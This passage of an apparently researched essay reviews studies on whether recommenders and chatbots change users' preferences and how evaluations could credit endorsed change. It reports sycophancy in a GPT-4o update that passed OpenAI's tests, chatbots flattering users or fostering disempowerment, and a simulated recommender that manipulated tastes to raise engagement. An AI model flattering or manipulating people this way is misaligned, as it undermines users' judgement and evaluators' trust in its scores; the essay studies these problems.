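That comparison is imperfect because personalisation also attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing. But Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and entropy fell by a similar 11.3%. This is strong evidence that personalised recommendations can narrow individual consumption, at least compared with a list of popular items.

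If non-listeners are included with an entropy of 0, however, average entropy rose by 21%, because personalisation led many more people to try a podcast. Those who did so covered fewer categories.

Listeners in the personalised group also differed more from one another, by about 6%. This is consistent with Chaney and colleagues' simulation, in which recommenders made people more alike, but recommending popular items did so most. Replacing a popularity list with personalised recommendations should therefore make people less alike, as it did on Spotify.

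The recommendations may also have slightly changed what people looked for, since the personalised group's entropy was 3.3% lower in parts of the app that the experiment did not alter. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly over the next 11 weeks, and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalisation evidently had little lasting effect on what people played. Years of it might have a larger effect, and these users had no existing podcast habits for a recommender to entrench.

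Other field experiments have had different results. As Holtz and colleagues recount, Claussen and colleagues found in 2019 that personalisation narrowed individual consumption, even in parts of a website without personalised recommendations. In the same year, Lee and Hosanagar found that a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly increased it, while reducing variety across all users. The results may differ because researchers measure variety differently. Someone who goes from buying five different thrillers to buying ten buys a wider range of products but no more genres.

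People's own choices can also narrow what they consume. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), users in every experimental group were more likely to click on those articles they were shown that were less diverse and repeated familiar content. A recommender that learns from clicks would probably strengthen this tendency, but it would not be the only cause of the narrowing.

### Experiments on political opinions

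The largest recent experiments on whether recommendations change people's minds concern politics. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and changed its recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes". Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, these changes had limited effects on opinions, and more partisan recommendations did not make attitudes detectably more polarised. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, had also worked on the 2017 simulation.

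The study was large and randomised, so it is strong evidence against the idea that briefly seeing slanted recommendations radicalises most people. It is much weaker evidence about long-term use. Participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes before the survey that measured their views, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a University of Pennsylvania account of the research. Political opinions may also be harder to shift than a taste for a genre.

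The finding does not count against entrenchment either, because researchers would also expect little change if recommendations fixed people's opinions. To tell a harmless recommender from one that entrenches opinions, they would need participants whose views would otherwise have changed, such as people learning about an unfamiliar issue over several months.

### Whether choosing by accuracy is the cause

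None of these studies isolates the effect of choosing a recommender by its offline accuracy. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, and the YouTube experiments varied how slanted the recommendations were. A direct test would randomly assign people to either the recommender that scored best on a held-out test or one chosen by a different rule, and later compare what the two groups wanted.

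The nearest evidence comes from simulations. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, 2026) repeatedly retrained eight personalised recommenders on film, music and shopping data, and measured accuracy and variety in each round. Some recommenders reduced variety and favoured popular items more over time. Newer neural models were sometimes less accurate than older methods but recommended more of the catalogue. In such cases, a company that chose by accuracy alone would pick the recommender that showed users less of the catalogue.

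Recommenders with similar accuracy can differ in how much they narrow what people see. Holzleitner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Jannach and others in which similarly accurate recommenders differed greatly in how strongly they favoured popular items. A company choosing between two such systems could therefore get very different long-term results.

These simulations are evidence about what users are exposed to rather than what they prefer. Holzleitner and colleagues programmed each simulated user to pick one of 30 recommendations at random and usually rate it about 4 out of 5, so the users had no tastes that a recommender could entrench.

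## When what users choose differs from what they endorse

To test the penalty claim, that tests give lower scores to systems that support reflective change, researchers need people who can report both what they are drawn to and what they would like to want. Simulated users with no tastes of their own can't do this. Two groups have compared the two kinds of report for news articles and tweets. Studies of chatbots have mostly compared people's immediate approval with what happened later.

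### Recommending what people would like to want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two news recommenders, one for people's actual preferences and one for their ideal preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

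In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to receive the article one model predicted they would actually most want to read, the article another model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random article, all from the same set of ten. Both personalised recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The two models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their picks differed. For these people, the actual-preference model was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference model was more likely to pick personal finance tips.

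Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the later ratings also came from people who had declined it.

| Measure (scales run to 7 unless marked) | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
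| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that compared the two recommenders by clicks or by how much readers said they enjoyed the article would have rejected the ideal-preference one. It drew 23% fewer clicks, and most people offered one of its articles chose to get a random one instead. Yet it did better on every other measure in the table, including willingness to use the service again, although the difference on that measure was small.

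The experiment tested only one article per person in a single session, and all the results except the choice of article are self-reported. The researchers also picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary news feed.

A more basic limit is that the experiment did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed. The researchers had expected readers of actual-preference articles to be keener to read similar ones in future, but the data did not support this. Among people who had turned the recommended article down but read it anyway, those with an ideal-preference article were keener on similar ones by 0.27 points. Perhaps some of them were discovering that they liked such articles. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, it was at the threshold of statistical significance, and it concerns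 what people said they would do. The experiment therefore supports the part of the penalty claim that says clicks can penalise a recommender for serving people's ideals. It is unknown whether months of such recommendations would bring people's tastes closer to those ideals.

### Ranking tweets by what readers say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on a working service. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. As a baseline, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including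 whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological baseline. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied among the baseline tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
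| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. For political tweets, therefore, time spent favoured the engagement ranking while stated preference favoured the chronological one. For tweets in general the two measures agreed, though only just. Engagement can evidently be a tolerable guide to what people say they want on most subjects but a poor one on politics, so a test based on engagement would not penalise every system that served stated preferences.

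To explore an alternative, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. This list had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, and partisan and hostile content than the engagement ranking.

The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore expose people to more of what they already believe, which is closer to entrenchment than to reflective change. A quick "yes" to a tweet is also very different from endorsing it after considering it with adequate information.

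The side effect may be avoidable, because when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. The list also had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents that a reader could have accepted. The study captured a single moment, so it cannot show how either ranking would affect people's views over time.

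A company can use both behaviour and surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. A recommender that gets fewer clicks may still retain more users, so the size of any penalty depends on which behaviour the company measures.

### How ChatGPT's tests missed sycophancy

Chatbot developers collect reactions too, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

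OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested the model's behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

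Training was probably part of the cause. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

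In this case, a bad system scored too well on a test, which is a different error from penalising a good one. The two errors are linked when a company has to choose between versions, because a high score for flattery can lead it to reject a version that users would prefer on reflection. But OpenAI gave no figures for what users thought before and after, so we can't tell whether the people who liked the update in testing changed their minds or other users disliked it from the start.

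The episode is also a reason to have some fixed standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Following users' latest reactions moved the model away from that standard. Checking the model against the Spec could have caught the problem.

### Immediate approval and later judgement

Researchers can most easily test whether users would take back their approval in settings where the facts come out later. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 people in the shopping task described earlier. Each participant used a chatbot trained on either immediate or later ratings, rated it, learned whether anything they had bought had the required feature, and then rated the chatbot again.

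| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' ratings barely differed the first time and then differed by more than a point the second time. However, the purchase was hypothetical and, as in the simulation, the later ratings reflected new facts rather than new preferences.

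Approval can also fade with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". Relationship-seeking behaviour included joking, simulating emotion and showing personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model, and each talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

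In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful overall, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Yet they reported more sadness when conversations with these versions ended, and this gap grew over the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used to train chatbots systematically overestimate long-term approval. A one-session test would have exaggerated the lead but still picked the version that people found more engaging a month later. It would have missed the growing attachment, an induced shift that conversation ratings do not measure.

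Other effects may appear outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the longest of which followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters 12 times with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. People consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding, but those who used it were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

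That difference is small, and the group using the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people. The chatbot's style did not affect participants' emotional well-being either. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect of everyday use may be smaller still.

In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers did not test whether a warning about later effects would have changed this choice, so it is unclear whether people would regret it.

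### Ratings of real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

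To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then told Claude they regretted it.

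Part of this difference comes from the method, although it looks like approval turning into regret. The classifier often identified these cases because users expressed regret, and someone who has just complained about advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from early approval to later regret. Anthropic also acknowledges that people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

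The result for false beliefs is a more serious problem for the proposal to ask users later, because people who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more favourable ratings than average. They approved of the influence because it had worked on them, as it had on Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she no longer minded eating badly.

High user ratings for disempowering answers don't necessarily produce a reward model that favours them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick among them. Selecting for higher scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model did not strongly favour them but gave little protection against them.

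Flattery also does less harm in some settings than these studies might suggest. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's choices more accurate on average when there was a right answer. The study found little evidence that users' choices would push developers towards more harmful flattery. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly preferred sycophantic models, even though these models could worsen their judgement. The difference may depend on the task, because a chatbot has useful information to add to a factual decision but usually gets only one side of a quarrel.

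### Posturing and paternalism

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that participants may give the answers they think researchers want. Someone who reports feeling better off after reading finance tips than after reading about a paternity scandal may be describing how they think a sensible person should feel.

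Khambatta and colleagues' results can't rule this out. Participants did not have to pay the monthly price they named, and a wish to seem sensible could have raised their ratings both before and after reading. The tweets offer some evidence against posturing. Readers who wanted to look fair-minded could have asked for more tweets from the other side, but their answers removed many of those tweets and left hostility towards opponents about the same.

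Behaviour can also support what people say about their ideals. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues) cites an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, they used Facebook 22% less and reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the earlier use was habit. The break may instead have changed what people wanted, but either way their earlier clicks were a poor guide to what they would choose after time away.

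Morewedge and colleagues also observe that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Few people see a watch list, so its owner has little reason to use it to impress others, though they may still be trying to impress themselves. Morewedge and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with surveys and studying where the two disagree, rather than replacing behavioural data with surveys, because people often cannot explain their own preferences.

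A separate objection is that a designer who distrusts clicks could use "ideal preferences" as an excuse for paternalism, giving people what the designer thinks is good for them. Khambatta and colleagues reply that an ordinary nudge requires someone to decide what is best for everybody, whereas their recommender learned each person's own ideals.

Their data support this reply only weakly. In the first study, people gave an average ideal rating of 68.3 out of 100 to the article the model picked for them, and 65.1 to the single article with the highest average ideal rating. Recommending that article to everyone would have done almost as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with unusual ideals. The model's top pick was among a person's own top three of the ten articles at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. The model would therefore often have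 recommended an article the person did not especially want to want.

A better reply is that ranking by clicks is not neutral either. When a viewer wants to enjoy documentaries but keeps choosing thrillers, a company that counts only her choices has decided which of her wishes matters. Khambatta and colleagues would let users make more of this decision, for example by asking for more articles about retirement savings and fewer about celebrities, whatever they click on.

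The same problem arises when people ask an assistant to tell them what to do. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement can disempower them even with good intentions. But they acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and that deferring is not harmful in itself. Someone who asks for a finished break-up message may have thought it over and decided they want help with the wording. A developer who trained an assistant to refuse all such requests, hoping to protect users' judgement, would override that decision.

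Giving users control helps only if they can use it at the right moment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people pick a chatbot after three short exchanges with each, most picked the flattering one. Alice instead chose in advance, asking her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. If the service lets her change that setting whenever she is hungry, she can decide what to have for dinner tonight but has less control over what she eats in the long run.

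## Building an evaluation that can credit endorsed change

To credit a recommender with helping the viewer enjoy history documentaries, an evaluator would have to know what she wanted beforehand, how her tastes would have changed without the recommender, and what she thinks of the change later. Held-out tests provide none of this information. Researchers have methods for getting most of it, and the steps below list them in the order an evaluator could use them, from quick tests on simulated users to slow ones on real people.

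### Writing down whose judgement counts

As Bob's case showed, scoring by a person's initial preferences can favour a different system from scoring by their final ones. Evaluators should choose which preferences to score by, and record that choice in writing, before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever preferences make their favourite system look better. For the viewer, the rule might be to count both her wish at the start and her opinion three months after the test, and to treat her clicks in between only as a record of what she watched.

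The evaluator then needs a record of that wish. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people tune a feed with plain-language instructions, such as a request for more posts on a topic, so that their conscious goals can override habitual clicking. The service would log the instructions, and users could turn each one up or down and revise it if they changed their minds. If the service kept the old versions, an evaluator could also use the log as a dated history of what each person wanted.

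But people often describe their goals badly. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a guided interview to help people notice gaps in how they had described the feed they wanted. Participants significantly preferred custom feeds built from their interview answers on the social network Bluesky to feeds built from their own unaided descriptions. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) introduced another tool for designing Bluesky feeds and compared three versions of it in a study of ten people. Participants' experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could check the result and repair it.

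These studies are fair evidence that people can set goals for a feed, but they don't show whether a feed that follows those goals changes anyone's tastes. Callard's objection also applies, since someone who has never enjoyed documentaries may be unable to say what there is to enjoy. It is safer to ask which direction she wants her tastes to take, and which kinds of persuasion she would object to, than to ask her to judge films she cannot yet appreciate.

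### Simulated users who stay put, drift or are open to change

In a simulation, the evaluator decides how each user's preferences change, and so knows whether a change was real. For example, a stable user might prefer thrillers throughout. A drifting user might turn to documentaries in the third month, whatever the service shows. An open user might want to like documentaries but come to enjoy them only after seeing several good ones.

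| Recommender | Stable user | Drifting user | Open user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's whole history | Serves well | Falls behind | Doesn't help |
| Follows recent choices | Serves well | Catches up | Doesn't help |
| Adds documentaries for everyone | Wastes space | Helps by luck | Helps |
| Follows recent choices and adds documentaries on request | Serves well | Catches up | Helps |

A test that used only stable users could not tell most of these recommenders apart.

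An evaluator can create a crude kind of drift from a real log. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) splits a log into two equal periods and gives half of the items in the later period new labels, so that the recommender treats them as items it has never seen. This lets the researchers control when the change happens and how large it is. But the method relabels items without changing people's tastes, and nothing the recommender shows can affect what happens next. Evaluating recommenders for open users requires a simulation in which preferences respond to recommendations.

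A simulation can build in the very assumption the test was supposed to examine. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to stand in for a user and choose between two recommended lists. The model is given the items the person liked before, and the method assumes that the person will prefer lists that fit the same pattern, so every simulated user is stable. The paper also describes evaluation as a funnel, in which cheap offline estimates eliminate most candidates and only the rest reach a live test. A recommender that would help open users could therefore be eliminated before anyone had tried it.

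Simulated users also match real ones poorly over several years, so this step is better at exposing faults than at predicting benefits.

### Reporting changed and unchanged users separately

An average over all users can hide a difference between those whose tastes changed and those whose tastes didn't. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) compared a recommender designed to follow changing preferences with UniSRec, an earlier one that relies on item descriptions. On purchases by 99,355 Amazon users, the two effectively tied, with overall nDCG scores of 0.0643 and 0.0641. When Bae sorted users by how much their purchases had changed, the new recommender ranked items better for the quarter who had changed most and the quarter who had changed least, while UniSRec ranked them better for everyone in between. UniSRec had the better hit rate in all three groups.

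Oddly, a recommender built for change also does well with the people who changed least, and Bae leaves the reason open. The way people were sorted into groups may be part of the reason. On average, 92.2% of the items people bought in a given month were new to them, but someone who buys headphones in May and a coat in October has not necessarily changed their taste. Repeated ratings would be a better basis for the groups, ideally three rounds so that the evaluator can separate change from noise.

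In a live test, evaluators can also go wrong by comparing only the people who changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people change under one recommender and 300 of 1,000 under another. The 100 and the 300 are different sorts of people, because the recommenders affected who ended up in each group, so comparing their satisfaction is misleading. The evaluator should group people by something measured before the test, such as whether they said they wanted to change, and treat the number who do change as an outcome of the test.

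The equivalent step for a reward model is to separate questions that have a right answer from questions of taste, and then ask the same people the taste questions again later.

### Estimating induced shifts before release

The most developed method for this step is the one in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on induced shifts. They represent a user's preferences and each item as directions, and measure engagement by how closely the two line up. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The method learns from a log of the lists each user saw and the items they chose:

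1. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates what the user's preferences are now.
2. A fixed choice rule turns those preferences into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real picks.
3. To test an unreleased recommender, the evaluator has it produce a list, simulates the user's pick, adds both to the history and repeats. The network's estimates then trace how preferences would move.

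The evaluator has to assume the choice rule, because nobody observes preferences directly. Someone who picks thrillers 80% of the time might like them a little and choose carefully, or love them and choose carelessly. Carroll and colleagues got similar estimates when they tried a moderately wrong rule, but a worse one distorted them more. A wrong rule also tends to predict choices less well, so the evaluator has a way to detect it.

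They then score the forecast against two reference points, the user's initial preferences and the natural shift expected under random recommendations. For each, they calculate

distance = Σ (engagement with the chosen items − engagement the same items would get under the reference preferences)

A penalised recommender is trained on its ordinary engagement plus the engagement its chosen items would get under each reference, all weighted equally.

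They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting around 130°. Random recommendations moved most users towards 80°. The researchers also made users more predictable around 270°, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. An item at 270° would score −0.77 with someone still at 130°. The table gives total scores for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, either for the next pick only or for the long run.

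| | Next pick, no penalty | Long run, no penalty | Next pick, penalised | Long run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Fit to initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Fit to natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned for the long run got the most engagement. It did this by changing users' tastes so that they watched things their earlier selves would have got nothing from. This recommender would have scored highest on an engagement test. Adding the penalty removed most of the effect but reduced engagement by about 30%.

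A recommender trained on three measures can be expected to do well on them. More encouragingly, one trained entirely on the learned model, without access to the simulated users, did almost as well on the true measures. The model's forecasts were less reliable. For the unpenalised long-run recommender, it estimated the fit to natural shifts at 2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so an evaluator could have used it to compare the two, but an evaluator who approved any recommender scoring above zero would have approved the worse one.

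The logs were also unusually helpful because they came from recommenders that chose much of what they showed at random. Commercial logs rarely have that much variety, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method would probably need far more data to work with real users. They also say they set up the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from manipulating users. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect manipulation, but not how common manipulation is.

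### Why the penalty can punish good change

Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" reference because relying on them alone would cause lock-in, so they added natural shifts and spread the weight over several measures. For existing users, an earlier recommender may have shaped even the initial preferences. The paper gives a method for estimating what these users wanted before they joined and simulating their history under a different recommender, but those estimates were generally less accurate.

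Adding natural shifts does not solve the problem in the viewer's case. Suppose she scores thrillers at 0.8 and documentaries at 0.1. A new recommender would raise her score for documentaries to 0.9, while a random feed would raise it only to 0.2 and leave her score for thrillers unchanged. The table compares ten evenings of documentaries after she has learned to enjoy them with ten evenings of thrillers if she never does.

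| | Ten documentaries | Ten thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 9 | 8 |
| Fit to initial preferences | 1 | 8 |
| Fit to natural shifts | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 24 |

Engagement slightly favours the documentaries, but the penalised total favours the thrillers two to one. The figures would be the same if her new taste were a compulsion she regretted. The calculation leaves out her wish to change because the method infers preferences from what people pick. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this misses what people want in the long term.

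They say that a recommender that departs from these references deserves investigation. The method works well for the viewer when evaluators use it this way. They would learn that the new recommender is likely to change people like her, and could ask those people about the change. The method becomes a problem when training automatically penalizes the departure, because then nobody asks them.

### Keeping a comparison group

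Forecasts have to be checked on real people, whose tastes drift even without personalised recommendations. The evaluator therefore needs to give a randomly chosen group little or no personalisation, for example by showing them a list of popular items, as Spotify's podcast experiment did. Drift should affect this group and the personalised group alike, so the remaining difference between them estimates the shift that personalisation induced.

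*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) reports a field test in which Spotify users chose a genre they were curious about and spent six weeks with a tool that made playlists from it. A slider let them move between typical examples of the genre and songs closer to their own taste. Of the 338 who completed two sessions, 251 completed all four. By the end, their most-played tracks had moved slightly towards the chosen genre, by 0.034 on a scale where most starting distances lay between 0 and 1. The study had no control group without the tool, and Liang and Willemsen say they cannot tell whether the tool was responsible. They had also asked people to listen to the playlists, so some of the movement may only reflect people doing as they were asked. Less frequent Spotify users moved more, which is consistent with that.

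In the randomised part of the study, people whose first playlist had more typical examples of the genre moved further towards that genre than people whose first playlist was more personalised. This is better evidence that the tool affected what people played, but it still isn't evidence that the tool changed what they liked.

A comparison group can also be contaminated. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested whether a short-video service with billions of users would benefit from reserving some slots for new and rarely seen videos. In an ordinary A/B test, a good video discovered by one group soon reaches the other, which hides the benefit. They therefore divided the videos along with the users, so that 5% of users, for instance, would see only their own 5% of the videos. With reserved slots, about 50% more videos became popular over three months, at every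 level of popularity from 10,000 positive responses to 10 million.

Su and colleagues hid a random part of a video catalogue from some people for four weeks to test whether a larger supply mattered to users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. In a separate six-week live test, a ranking system that explored more raised the number of topics people responded well to by 1.25% and also raised the number of satisfied daily users.

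This is the strongest deployed example of measuring a benefit that ordinary tests miss, but it is only a partial model for measuring endorsed change. The service predicted satisfaction from surveys and did not ask people whether they were glad their interests had widened. The comparison group also had the usual personalised feed, so the tests measured the effect of exploring more rather than that of personalisation.

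Researchers outside the companies can now run some tests of this kind. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers to ordinary users and records what several other algorithms would have recommended to each of them. It warns that groups on a social network still influence one another. An unpersonalised feed may also drive people away, leaving only those who didn't mind it in the comparison group, so the evaluator has to count the people who quit.

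### What Constructive Alignment adds

Knowing that a recommender changed someone does not settle whether the change was welcome. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* is the most explicit recent attempt to build that judgement into a system's objective, as one of five limits on how the system may pursue a person's well-being. Kanwal and Tran call this limit reflective endorsement and write it as

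D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, *D* is how dissatisfied someone with those preferences would be when looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

Scoring by θ_T has the same weakness as any scoring by the final self, because the system helped to produce the preferences used to evaluate it. Alice's assistant would therefore pass. Kanwal and Tran mention that the limit could instead cover a window of time, but they use the final moment for simplicity. A window that opened before the system had any influence would remove much of the problem.

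Their other limits help less than one might hope. One of them caps the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments. Suppose the viewer's conflict counts as 1 for each month that she wants to like documentaries but doesn't. If an assistant helps her learn to like them in six months, the total is 6. If it talks her out of the ambition in one month, the total is 1, so the assistant that made her give up would do better under the cap.

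Another limit forbids the system from increasing factual errors. It would probably protect Bob from conspiracy theories, but it wouldn't cover a viewer who has lost patience with slow films, because that isn't a factual error. A further limit caps how far and how fast average preferences may move from where a baseline system would have taken them. Because this limit compares averages, a recommender that was equally likely to push a person towards either of two opposite extremes could pass. The limit also restricts changes a person asked for as tightly as changes they would hate.

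The baseline is the most useful idea in Kanwal and Tran's proposal because it can depend on the setting. In education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. For a viewer who has asked for help, the right baseline might be a friend who knows a lot about history films, and that would permit much more change than a random feed would. But they leave the baseline, the distance measures and all the tolerances open and report no experiments, so their proposal works better as a list of things to measure than as a test a company could run.

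### Asking before the change and again after a delay

People's final judgment may be compromised, so the evaluator also asks them what they want before the test. The evaluator asks again after they have spent time away from the system and know what it did.

| | Endorses the change later | Does not endorse it later |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it beforehand** | The system earns credit | The experiment failed, and the system should let the person stop |
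| **Did not want it beforehand** | A discovery or a manipulation, so the evaluator investigates | The system harmed the person |

The bottom-left cell contains both Alice and someone who stumbled on a film they loved. Crediting every change in that cell would reward manipulation, but a system shouldn't be penalised for happy accidents either. An evaluator can look at how the change came about, especially whether the system hid anything the person would have wanted to know.

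The delay matters because early reactions can be misleading. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) had people choose an unfamiliar genre and listen to 120 songs in six steps. One group got songs from the genre immediately. Two others moved towards it gradually from music they already liked. The immediate group liked the genre more at the start but soon liked it less, while the gradual groups liked it more and more. At the end, the gradual groups rated their affinity for the genre at 4.87 out of 7 on average, and the immediate group rated theirs at 1.94.

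The gradual groups also liked more songs overall (44.8 against 14.3), but that comparison is biased in their favor because their early songs were close to what they already enjoyed. Only 21 people finished, six of them in the immediate group, and some participants worked for the music video service involved. The study is promising evidence that how people are introduced to a new taste matters. It ended within 14 days, so nobody knows whether the new taste lasted.

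*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) offers a better timetable for measuring change. The study followed 110 people for 12 weeks, with four weeks of ordinary listening, four weeks of daily electronic music recommendations and four more weeks without them. Participants answered the same questionnaire at the start, weekly during the recommendations and at the end. The researchers report lasting effects on attitudes, including greater openness to the genre. But they picked the genre themselves, and both groups received recommendations, which differed only in how varied they were.

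Asking people beforehand can change them, for example by reminding the viewer of an ambition she had forgotten. An evaluator could measure this effect by asking only half of the participants. People who drop out are a bigger problem. If 30% drop out and 80% of the rest endorse the change, the share of the whole group that endorses it could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

### Keeping the results apart

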